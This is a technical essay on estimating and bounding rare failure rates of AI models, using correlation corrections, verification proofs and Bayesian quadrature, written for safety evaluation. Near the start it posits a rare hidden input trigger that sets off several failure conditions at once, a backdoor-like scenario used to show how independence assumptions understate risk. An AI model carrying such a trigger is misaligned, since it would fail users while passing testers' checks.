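An error bar for chance would not have shown which estimates were bad. If each candidate grid were valid or not independently of the others, the number of valid grids would have a standard deviation of about the square root of its mean. For the estimate of 15,218, that is 123, which gives a 95% range of roughly 14,980 to 15,460. Kilfoil's estimate is excellent for most purposes, but it differs from the true number by more than 100 million standard deviations calculated this way.

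Other arguments do show that the first two estimates are wrong. A single solved puzzle is enough to rule out 0.00003. It also rules out 15,218, because relabelling its digits gives 9! = 362,880 different valid grids. But this takes a new idea about Sudoku, and it shows only that the true number is at least 362,880, not that the second estimate is too low by 17 orders of magnitude.

### A risk of one in a billion billion

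The same mistake matters more when the estimate is a risk, such as the 10⁻¹⁸ in ARC's example of three conditions presumed independent. If we know only that each condition has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the probability that all three occur together could be anything from 0 to 10⁻⁶. That range is a worst-case error bar, covering every possible relation between the conditions. If we could prove that two of them are independent, the upper limit would fall to 10⁻¹², because all three cannot occur together more often than those two do.

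Even a very weak relation between the conditions can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that sets off all three conditions. The trigger accounts for only a thousandth of the cases in which each condition holds, so a tester who studied the conditions one at a time could easily miss it. But it raises the probability of catastrophe from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to include such doubts. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that we want is

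P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In our example, A is the claim that the three conditions are independent, so P(X | A) is 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that they are not independent, and take P(X | not A) at its upper limit of 10⁻⁶. Then P(X) is 0.999 × 10⁻¹⁸ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁹, which is a billion times the original estimate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more refined calculation that lowered P(X | A) to 10⁻³⁰ would make no practical difference.

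Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty tends to raise an extremely low risk estimate, because almost any other value is higher. In this example, the true risk could be at most 10⁻¹⁸ below the estimate but nearly 10⁻⁶ above it. They also apply their argument to itself. Even someone 90% sure that we should take risk estimates at face value, and 10% sure of the correction, would end up at about 10⁻¹⁰.

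The 10⁻⁹ risk per request is an average over two very different possibilities. Suppose an assistant handles 100 million requests a day for 100 days, or 10¹⁰ requests in all. With 99.9% probability the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁸ and there will almost certainly be no catastrophes, and with 0.1% probability the rate is up to 10⁻⁶ and there could be 10,000. The average risk gives ten expected catastrophes, which would make at least one almost certain if requests failed independently, but they all share the same flaw. A developer deciding whether to release the assistant therefore needs to know both possibilities as well as the average.

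### Where could the probability of a flaw come from?

The corrected risk is proportional to P(not A), and the 0.1% used above was only an assumption. Ord and colleagues look for evidence about P(not A) in how often scientific work turns out to be wrong. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher.

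They also estimate the chance of error from the number of steps in an argument. A safety argument for a particle accelerator in the United States took around 30 steps to reach a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of far lower probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, practically all of the risk comes from the chance of a flaw in the argument.

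These error rates are poor guides to a deductive estimate for a neural network. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into inadequate theories, inadequate models of the situation, and mistakes in calculation. The network's weights are known exactly, so the estimate doesn't depend on a physical theory of the network that could be wrong. A program does the arithmetic, and other people can check the program. The main doubt concerns what the calculation leaves out, such as the millions of third-order cumulants that covariance propagation sets to zero in a single layer. If each of them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, an error would be practically certain, but most such errors would hardly affect the answer. Counting steps can't settle the more important question of whether any of them, alone or together, changes the answer by a large factor.

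The method's record on other networks is more relevant evidence, although it again raises the problem of choosing a class. If the method had worked on n comparable networks without a serious failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on P(not A) with 95% confidence. Supporting the 0.1% would take about 3,000 networks. Keeping the second term of the formula down to 10⁻¹⁸ would require P(not A) to be below 10⁻¹², which would take about 3 trillion networks. Evaluators would also need to know the true answer for each network, which is hard to find when the events are too rare to sample.

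A second argument can reduce the doubt much faster. If two arguments for the same low risk each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The upper limit on the second term then falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹². Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for combining arguments in this way. Its arguments were that any tiny black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that they would probably be harmless if they did not, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

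But multiplying the two probabilities of a flaw itself relies on the presumption of independence. Two versions of cumulant propagation that both ignore the same high-order relation could fail on the same network for the same reason, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

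## Can the error be bounded by proof?

A proof that the true value lies in a stated range would remove the doubts about overlooked relations, because a valid proof has to allow for every relation it has not ruled out. Such a range always contains the true value, not just 95% of the time. Mathematicians have long proved such ranges for numerical integration, which estimates the average of a function f from its values at chosen points.

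### Bounds for numerical integration

Suppose f has a single input x between 0 and 1. The trapezoid rule divides this interval into m equal strips, joins the values of f at each strip's ends with a straight line, and averages the lines. If the second derivative of f never exceeds M in size, then on a strip from a to b, f differs from the line by at most M(x − a)(b − x)/2. Adding this up over all the strips gives a maximum error of M/(12m²). With M = 12 and 100 strips, the error is at most 0.0001. Doubling the number of strips divides the bound by four, whereas random sampling needs 16 times as many runs to reduce its error by the same factor.

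With many inputs, a regular grid needs too many points. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods use points that cover the space more evenly than random ones, and the Koksma–Hlawka inequality bounds their error by V × D. V is the variation of f, which for a single input is the total of all its rises and falls. D is the discrepancy of the points, which is the largest difference between the share of points in a box and the box's volume, over all boxes with one corner at the origin.

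The proof for one input uses integration by parts. If F(x) is the share of points at or below x, the error equals the absolute value of the integral of (F(x) − x)f′(x). Since |F(x) − x| is never larger than D, and the integral of |f′(x)| is V, the error is at most V × D.

To apply this to a failure rate, let f be 1 where a model fails and 0 elsewhere, and suppose the failures fill k separate intervals. Then f rises and falls at most once per interval, so V is at most 2k. For n evenly spaced points, D is 1/(2n), so the error is at most k/n. If the tester knows that there is at most one failure interval, n runs without a failure at these points prove that the failure rate is at most 1/n. This bound is certain, and it is tighter than the 3/n from random sampling. But if the tester doesn't know an upper limit on k, the runs don't bound the failure rate.

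With two or more inputs, the variation in the inequality is infinite if the failure region has a slanted edge, so the bound is infinite too. The usual bounds on D are proportional to (ln n)^d/n for d inputs, which keeps growing until n reaches e^d. The method can still be accurate when its bound is useless. In the 1990s, Paskov and Traub used it to price a mortgage security, an integral with hundreds of inputs, and it beat random sampling by one to three orders of magnitude.

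### Evaluations alone prove nothing

Both bounds need a property of f (M or V) that a tester usually doesn't know and can't learn from any finite number of evaluations. Suppose f has been evaluated at points x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1, and let P(x) = (x − x₁)²(x − x₂)²…(x − xₙ)². P is zero at these points and positive everywhere else, so its integral I is positive. For any constant c, the function f + cP agrees with f at every tested point, but its integral differs by cI. Since c can be any number, the evaluations are compatible with every value of the integral. If f is a score between 0 and 1, we can instead change it to 1 everywhere except very close to the tested points, which brings its average as near to 1 as we like.

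Choosing each point based on earlier results does not help. One can run the algorithm on f, note which points it uses, and build a second function that matches f at those points but differs elsewhere. A deterministic algorithm gets the same values on the second function, so it picks the same points and gives the same answer. In *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms*, Clancy, Ding and colleagues (2013) built such a function for a standard integration routine in MATLAB. The function's integral was about 0.37, but the routine returned 0 with its error tolerance set to 10⁻¹⁴. Random sampling avoids this problem because the points are drawn at random after f is fixed, so nobody can build f around them.

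A language model has a finite but enormous number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. If all of them are equally likely, a billion runs without a failure prove only that the failure rate is at most 1 − 10⁻³⁸. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the general result that any method that only queries the model and never certifies a false claim needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs.

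### Assuming that the function has no narrow spikes

A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about f, and some assumptions are easier to justify than others. Clancy and colleagues assume something about the shape of f but not its size. They write the trapezoid bound as V′/(8m²), where V′ is the total of all the rises and falls in the slope of f. They define S as the average distance between the slope of f and the overall slope of f, which is f(1) − f(0). They assume that V′ ≤ τS, where the user chooses τ. The functions that satisfy this form a cone, meaning that if f is one of them, so is any multiple of f.

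This assumption lets the algorithm bound its own error from the values it has computed. The steps are:

- Calculate Ŝ, the value of S for the straight-line approximation to f. They prove that S is at most Ŝ + V′/(2m).
- Replace V′ by its upper limit τS. Rearranging gives S ≤ Ŝ/(1 − τ/(2m)), provided that m is more than τ/2.
- V′ is then at most τ times this limit, so the error is at most τŜ/(4m(2m − τ)).

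The algorithm adds strips until this bound is below the user's tolerance.

The choice of τ determines how narrow a spike f may have. In a test on 10,000 functions that each had a single bump, τ = 1,000 allowed bumps at least 0.008 wide. Starting from that value, the algorithm was right for 88% of the functions, though it sometimes warned that it had reached its computing limit, and wrong without warning for 12%. Starting from τ = 10, it was wrong without warning for 75%. Three common MATLAB routines were wrong without warning for between 71% and 92%. The algorithm can sometimes detect from its evaluations that τ is too small, and then raises it, but it can never confirm that τ is large enough.

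A similar condition for prompts is hard to think of, because changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer. One candidate is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against imposing such bounds on language models, because they loosen with every layer and rule out the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks need.

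### Bounding a network's outputs from its weights

A tester who has the weights can prove things about a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody has run. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts from a range for each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the method applies it to both ends of the range.

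The small network from earlier has h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and u = h₁ + h₂ − 1, and here a failure means that u exceeds 3. If x lies between −3.5 and 3.5, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 3.5, so the method gives a range of −1 to 6 for u. The true maximum is 2.5. The range is too wide because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to be large together, when at least one of them is always 0.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the inputs into pieces and bounding u on each one. For x between 0 and 3.5, h₂ is 0, so u is between −1 and 2.5 and this piece is safe, as is the piece from −3.5 to 0. For x above 4.5, u is at least 3.5, so every input there fails, as does every input below −4.5. Adding up the probabilities of the proved pieces puts the failure rate between 0.7 and 47 in 100,000. Splitting further until only values of |x| from 3.9 to 4.1 remain undecided narrows the range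 to between 4.1 and 9.6 in 100,000. The true rate is 6.3 in 100,000. Treating u as normal gave about 5 in 100 million, with no sign that the estimate was wrong.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) applies this idea with tighter bounds than plain intervals and splits the most probable undecided pieces first. Boetius, Leue and Sutter prove that the range is valid whenever the algorithm stops and that, under mild conditions, it shrinks towards the true value. They tested the algorithm on networks that steer uncrewed aircraft away from collisions, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The table gives the share of inputs on which three of these networks break a safety rule.

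| Network | Proved range after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% |
| N₄,₉ | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% |

An earlier method took between 4½ and 12½ hours to find the exact rates. A desktop computer can run a network of this size on 100,000 random inputs in seconds, which is enough to estimate the first network's rate to within about 0.07 percentage points with 95% confidence.

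The number of inputs limits the method more than the size of the network does. In another test, Boetius and colleagues checked networks that predict income from census data. With four inputs, widening the single hidden layer to as many as 10,000 neurons hardly changed the running time, although the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated. With ten neurons and seven inputs, the algorithm finished in under 30 minutes, but with eight inputs it reached the one-hour time limit without finishing.

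Later work looks for better places to split. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on whether a neuron inside the network is active. This suits ReLU networks, but the resulting pieces are no longer boxes, so their probabilities are harder to calculate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sample runs to find the border between safe and unsafe inputs, then splits along it. The samples only guide the search, so the range is still proved. When the tester isn't sure of the input distribution, *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives bounds that hold for every distribution compatible with what the tester knows.

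### One prompt at a time

For language models, the most practical proofs so far fix the prompt and bound the probability of a bad response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. Its algorithm builds a tree of partial responses, always extending the most probable one, and checks each finished response with a fixed program. If finished responses with a total probability of 70% pass the check and 5% fail it, the remaining 25% could pass or fail, so the probability of a bad response is between 5% and 30%.

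The method was used to check five models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a method based on sampling responses did.

Proving a prompt safe is harder when responses are long. Suppose the most likely response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Its total probability is about 7 in 10 billion, so the algorithm would have to finish at least 14 million responses to settle even 1% of the total probability. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues return to random sampling, drawing prompts from a distribution, proving a range for each and reporting a confidence interval for the share that are risky.

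### Compact proofs

Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is as long as the computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how much shorter a proof can be if it uses an understanding of how the model works. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the about 17 million possible inputs.

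The models give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Each of the 102 proof strategies is a program that uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The number of arithmetic operations the program uses serves as the length of the proof.

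The "cubic" proof in the table relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simplified versions of an input, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original. The "sub-cubic" proofs are too short to check every combination of three numbers, so they bound parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for how the parts combine.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Implied limit on error rate |
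|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction for a shared number | 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The correction in the last row accounts for a relation between two parts of the model that depend on the same number. Finding the worst case of each part separately lets that number take two different values at once, which is impossible. A proof that overlooks such a relation still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of the shared number into one of the parts before finding the worst cases, which doubles the proved accuracy.

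Small errors with no pattern are the main obstacle to short proofs. If 10,000 errors of equal size have random signs, their sum is typically about 100 times a single error, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a sum 10,000 times as large as a single error. When Gross and colleagues replaced three of a model's matrices with simple approximations, each approximation was close, but the proved limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound worthless.

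A follow-up paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), studied other small networks and found that a better explanation of how they worked gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. People still had to write each proof by hand, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this. It uses a crosscoder, a separately trained tool that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of simpler features. The method gave useful bounds inside single layers of a 33-million-parameter language model, but none for the whole model. One reason is that the error limit at each layer is a multiple of the limit at the layer before, plus a new error. If the multiple were 2, a limit of 0.001 would grow to about a million after 30 layers.

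This work covers networks with up to 70 billion parameters when the prompt is fixed. For a whole distribution of inputs, its useful bounds cover only one-layer transformers and networks with a handful of inputs.

### Rare failures

Suppose a regulator requires a failure rate below 1 in a million. To prove this by branch and bound, a developer has to leave less than a millionth of the total probability undecided. After one minute, the proved range for the second aircraft network was 0 to 1.55%, so the network might never fail or might fail as often as once in 65 runs. The cubic proof's upper bound of 4.7% is 47,000 times the regulator's limit, while 3 million random runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that limit. A loose range can still be enough to reject a model. After an hour, the lower bound for the second aircraft network was 0.08%, which proves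 that it fails at least 800 times as often as the regulator allows.

Advocates of proof reply that bounds will tighten as people understand models better. Gross and colleagues have some evidence for this. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that more closely matched the explanation of how they worked. But their models had one layer and a task that can be described in one sentence, and we don't know whether large models have explanations good enough to give tight bounds.

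A second reply is to prove something easier. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends restricting the claim to sets of inputs with a simple formal description. In 2024, David Dalrymple and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a programme for proving that an AI system's effects on the world stay within formally stated limits, given a mathematical model of the world. For the coding assistant, a developer could put a small program between the assistant and the disk to block the deletion of any file the user hasn't listed. A proof that this program works would hold whatever the assistant did, so nobody would need to bound the behaviour of billions of weights. I think this is the strongest case for proof, but it requires an exact definition of the failure, which is feasible for deleted files and much harder for bad medical advice.

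Gross and colleagues suggest a third option, replacing the worst case with the typical case, as heuristic arguments do. Errors without a pattern would then mostly cancel, so the bounds would be much tighter, but the bounds would no longer be proved.

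## How does Bayesian quadrature produce an error bar?

Proved bounds are often loose because they must cover the worst-case function that fits the evaluations. Bayesian quadrature assigns probabilities to the functions that fit, so very odd ones get little weight. The tester chooses a prior distribution over possible functions f, updates it with the scores at the tested points, and calculates the resulting distribution of the mean of f. The error bar is a credible interval for that mean.

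### A calculation as inference

Bayesian quadrature belongs to probabilistic numerics, a field that treats a calculation as inference about an unknown number. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, illustrate the idea with the function exp(−sin²(3x) − x²). A computer can evaluate this function at any x in nanoseconds, but its integral has no simple formula, and a numerical method can use only finitely many of the function's values. Hennig et al. use probability to describe what remains unknown about the integral, a case of logical uncertainty.

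*A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the idea to Henri Poincaré, who in 1896 predicted unknown values of a function by treating its coefficients as normally distributed. By 1972, Mike Larkin had proposed that an integration method should report a probability distribution for the integral. The idea spread only after Persi Diaconis took it up in 1988 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1991. Diaconis wrote down a formula for a function and asked what it means to "know" the function.

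O'Hagan had already argued against random sampling in his 1987 paper "Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound". Rasmussen and Ghahramani describe his two objections in *Bayesian Monte Carlo*. One is that, with importance sampling, two people could evaluate f at the same points and get the same values, yet report different estimates because they drew the points from different distributions.

The other objection is that Monte Carlo doesn't take into account which inputs were drawn. Suppose a tester draws three inputs, the third is the same as the second, and the scores are 0, 1 and 1. Monte Carlo gives an average of 2/3, although the third run added no information. Averaging the scores of the two distinct inputs would give 1/2. Inputs that are nearly the same cause a milder version of this problem.

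The reply is that Monte Carlo's guarantee doesn't depend on a prior because the method ignores the positions. To use the positions, a tester has to assume how f at one input is related to f at another, and the error bar is then only as reliable as that assumption. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) point out in *Bayesian Quadrature* that Monte Carlo assumes nothing about f except that f² has a finite average.

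### From a prior to an error bar

The prior is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. It has a mean function, which we take to be zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance of f(x) and f(x′). The kernel determines how much we can learn about the score at one input from the score at another.

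A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)). Under this kernel, the scores at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are ℓ apart and 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart. Functions drawn from this prior are very smooth. The Matérn family of kernels gives rougher functions, with a parameter that controls how many times they can be differentiated.

Write I for the mean of f over the input distribution and y for the list of scores at the tested points x₁, …, xₙ. Since I is an average of values of f, it has a joint normal distribution with y. We need three sets of covariances:

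- K, the kernel matrix, has entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), the covariances between observed scores.
- z, the kernel mean at the tested points, has entries zᵢ, the average of k(x, xᵢ) over the input distribution. This is the covariance of I with the score at xᵢ.
- v is the average of k(x, x′) over two independent inputs, which is the variance of I before any testing.

Suppose we estimate I by a weighted sum of the scores, wᵀy. The expected squared error under the prior is v − 2wᵀz + wᵀKw, which is smallest when Kw = z, so the best weights are w = K⁻¹z. With these weights, the error I − wᵀy has a covariance of z − Kw = 0 with the observed scores. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so seeing the scores tells us nothing more about the error. Given the scores, I therefore has a normal distribution with

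mean zᵀK⁻¹y and variance v − zᵀK⁻¹z.

The variance depends only on the kernel and the positions of the points, not on the scores y, so a tester can calculate the error bar before running the model. Briol, Oates and colleagues (2015) note in *Probabilistic Integration* that this lets people prepare the points and weights in advance and reuse them. But surprising scores can't widen the error bar unless the tester fits parameters such as σ and ℓ to the scores.

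Bayesian quadrature is not a deductive method in the Alignment Research Center's sense, because it assumes that untested inputs behave like related tested ones.

### A Brownian-motion prior

Our example has a single input x, uniform between 0 and 1, and uses Brownian motion as the prior for f. Brownian motion is the limit of a random walk with many tiny independent steps. It starts at f(0) = 0, and its change over an interval of length h is normal with variance σ²h and independent of its changes over non-overlapping intervals. Its kernel is σ² min(x, x′).

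With σ = 1 and a single evaluation at x = 1, K is 1. The average of min(x, 1) is 1/2, so z is 1/2, and the average of min(x, x′) is 1/3, so v is 1/3. The estimate is f(1)/2, the area under a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to f(1) at x = 1, and its variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

With evaluations at 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, we can treat each strip between neighbouring points separately. Given the values at both ends of a strip, the expected path between them is a straight line, so the posterior mean is the trapezoid rule. The path's departures from these lines are independent between strips. Within a strip of width h, the departures at distances s and t from the left end, with s ≤ t, have covariance σ²s(h − t)/h. Integrating this covariance over all pairs of positions in the strip gives a variance of σ²h³/12. The n strips each have width 1/n, so the total variance is σ²/(12n²), and the standard deviation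 is σ/(n√12).

The value of σ does not affect the estimate. As Hennig and colleagues explain, one integration rule can correspond to many priors that give the same estimate with different error bars. A tester who has no other basis for choosing σ can fit it by maximum likelihood, picking the value that makes the observed scores most probable. Under the prior, each of the n changes between neighbouring points has variance σ²/n, so the fitted σ² is the sum of the squared changes.

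For f(x) = x² and n = 10, the changes are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. Their squares add up to 0.133, so σ is about 0.365. The results are:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Trapezoid estimate | 0.3350 |
| True mean | 0.3333 |
| Actual error | 0.0017 |
| Standard deviation, 0.365/(10√12) | 0.0105 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.314 to 0.356 |

The standard deviation is about six times the actual error because x² is much smoother than a Brownian path. One case isn't enough to tell how well such error bars match real errors in general. The average of ten random points would have a standard error of 0.094, nine times the Bayesian standard deviation.

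Fitting a single value of σ leaves out our uncertainty about σ. Briol and colleagues give σ² a prior and average over σ², which replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom. In this example, that widens the 95% interval from ±0.021 to ±0.023.

The error bar depends heavily on the probabilities the prior assigns to the function's possible values between the tested points. Suppose we add to x² a function that is zero at all ten tested points but has a mean of 0.1, as we did earlier to show that evaluations alone prove nothing. The scores, the estimate, the fitted σ and the error bar all stay the same, but the estimate is now wrong by about ten standard deviations. A proof would have to allow for this function, but the fitted prior assigns errors that large a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰.

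### What does the 95% refer to?

Owen (2019), in *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, notes that Monte Carlo treats f as fixed and the points as random, and that Bayesian quadrature does the reverse. Once f and the points are both chosen, neither method has any randomness left.

Owen's main criticism is that the Bayesian probability statement does not describe an objective frequency and is "not anybody's belief" either. It does not describe a frequency because nobody drew f from a Gaussian process. It is not quite a personal belief because people choose a kernel largely for being familiar and easy to compute with. They may have reason to think that f has two derivatives, but many different priors satisfy that condition.

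In their reply, *Rejoinder for "Probabilistic Integration"* (2018), Briol and colleagues concede that good priors are hard to construct, but argue that the alternatives also have weaknesses. Intervals from the central limit theorem are valid only in the limit of many runs, and worst-case bounds are usually far too pessimistic. They also suggest using a function's source code to help choose the prior. For a neural network, this would mean the architecture and weights, so such a prior would use some of the same information as a deductive estimate.

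### The standard deviation as a worst case

With σ = 1, the standard deviation in the Brownian example is 1/(n√12). This number also appears in a bound on the error that doesn't involve probability. Integration by parts shows that the error of the trapezoid rule on a strip with midpoint m is the integral of (m − x)f′(x) over the strip. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total error is at most the square root of the integral of (m − x)² over all the strips, which is 1/(n√12), times the square root of the integral of f′(x)², which we can call the size of f.

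So for functions of size 1 or less that start at 0, the error is at most 1/(n√12). The error reaches this limit when the function is a row of n identical arches that touch zero at every tested point.

Every kernel defines a measure of a function's size, and the functions of size 1 or less form the unit ball. *Rate-Optimal Randomised Kernel Quadrature* (Bandoni, Robert and Stoehr, 2026) states the general result that the posterior variance equals the square of the largest error over the unit ball. The Bayesian weights also minimise this largest error.

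The function x² has size √(4/3), or about 1.15, so its error with ten points is at most 1.15/(10√12) = 0.033. This bound is certain, but it is 20 times the actual error. To use it, a tester would need to know the size of f, which they can't learn from evaluations. The same was true of M and V in the earlier bounds.

The two readings apply to different functions, and Briol and colleagues say this often causes confusion. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process prior are generally too rough to have a finite size under the prior's kernel. For example, if we measure the size of a Brownian path from its changes between n points, the squared size is n on average, so it grows without limit as we add points. The worst-case reading therefore covers functions smoother than the prior's typical draws.

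### How quickly does the error shrink?

For a function with α derivatives and d inputs, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/d) if the points are well placed and α is more than d/2. The exponent comes from the gaps between points. With n points spread evenly over d dimensions, the distance from any input to the nearest point is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d), and the error is proportional to this distance raised to the power α. The Brownian example has α = 1 and d = 1, so its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

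Monte Carlo's typical error shrinks as n^(−1/2) for any number of inputs. The table compares the two for functions with three derivatives.

| Method | Rate | Increase in points needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian quadrature, 1 input | n^(−3) | 2.2 times |
| Bayesian quadrature, 2 inputs | n^(−1.5) | 4.6 times |
| Bayesian quadrature, 4 inputs | n^(−0.75) | 22 times |
| Bayesian quadrature, 5 inputs | n^(−0.6) | 46 times |
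| Monte Carlo, any number of inputs | n^(−0.5) | 100 times |

With six or more inputs, three derivatives are too few for the guarantee to apply. With 1,000 inputs, f would need more than 500 derivatives, and the advantage in the exponent could still be tiny. The rates also apply only once there are enough points to fill the space. Halving the gaps between points in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points.

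Stronger smoothness assumptions reduce this problem. Briol and colleagues prove a convergence rate close to n^(−α), with any number of inputs, for functions that can be differentiated α times in every input at once (mixed derivatives). Their result uses specially constructed quasi-Monte Carlo points.

It may be better to draw points from a flatter distribution than the input distribution itself. Bandoni and colleagues minimise an error bound and find that the sampling density should be proportional to the original density raised to the power 2d/(2α + d). For one normally distributed input and α = 2, this gives a normal distribution about 1.6 times as wide as the original.

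### Computing cost

Calculating the weights for n points takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of points makes it take eight times as long. In one of Owen's examples, a method that scales this way can handle 127 points in the time a simple average takes to handle about 2,000. If the simple average is more accurate for the same computing time, few users will switch to Bayesian quadrature for its error bar. Some combinations of points and kernels avoid most of this computation, including one by Jagadeeswaran and Hickernell that takes time roughly proportional to n log n.

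Owen accepts that the objection mostly disappears when a single evaluation of f takes a lot of time or effort. This can be true of language model tests, where a run may take minutes and a human may have to grade it, while a laptop can do the algebra for 1,000 points in under a second. Briol and colleagues recommend the method for such cases, but see no point in it when f is so easy to evaluate that the error can be made negligible.

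### Text inputs

The formulas also work for discrete inputs. *BayesSum* (2025) applies them with sums in place of integrals, and proves that the estimate converges to the true mean if f belongs to the kernel's function space. To use the formulas on prompts, a tester has to average the kernel over the input distribution. This average has a closed form for some kernels with simple distributions, such as the squared exponential kernel with normal inputs, but not for users' prompts. A tester can instead average the kernel over a large random sample of prompts, which takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model on them.

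A useful kernel is harder to find for prompts. Suppose we have no idea which prompts resemble each other, so we give every pair of different prompts the same correlation ρ and every score the same variance σ². The formulas then give all n tested prompts the same weight. When n is large, that weight is close to 1/n and the variance of the estimate is close to (1 − ρ)σ²/n, which has the same form as the Monte Carlo variance. So the method's advantage over a simple average comes entirely from knowing which inputs have related scores. If the tester chose the prompts by hand, there are no random draws to support the error bar either.

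*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) puts a separate prior on the unknown rate of some behaviour for each prompt in a fixed benchmark, so results on one prompt don't change the estimate for another. The method repeatedly chooses which prompt to run next, and needs fewer runs than it would if they were spread evenly across prompts. The paper mentions a Gaussian process over prompts as a possible extension that would need extra assumptions and much more computation.

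The most obvious kernel for text uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This kernel can treat two prompts as similar even when they call for different behaviour. For example, "clean up the project but keep the logs" and "clean up the project, including the logs" are nearly the same sentence, but deleting the logs is a failure only for the first.

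Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, compared embeddings with a kernel built from other models' results. For each pair of benchmark questions, they calculated the covariance of earlier models' scores. If models that fail one question usually fail another, a new model's score on the first helps predict its score on the second. The paper estimates the error rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, using 1% of each benchmark's questions. The table averages the results over the benchmarks.

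| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Benchmarks where it beat random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.7 | – |
| Other models' scores, random questions | 2.7 | 9 of 9 |
| Other models' scores, chosen questions | 1.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Embeddings, chosen questions | 10.6 | 2 of 9 |
| Embeddings tuned on past results, chosen questions | 7.3 | 4 of 9 |

Most of the improvement came from the other models' scores, and a smaller part from choosing the questions that most reduced the posterior variance. Embeddings did worse than random sampling on average, even after tuning. In a separate test that assumed no earlier results on the benchmark, embeddings with a prior mean of 50% beat random sampling on six of the nine, so their performance seems unstable.

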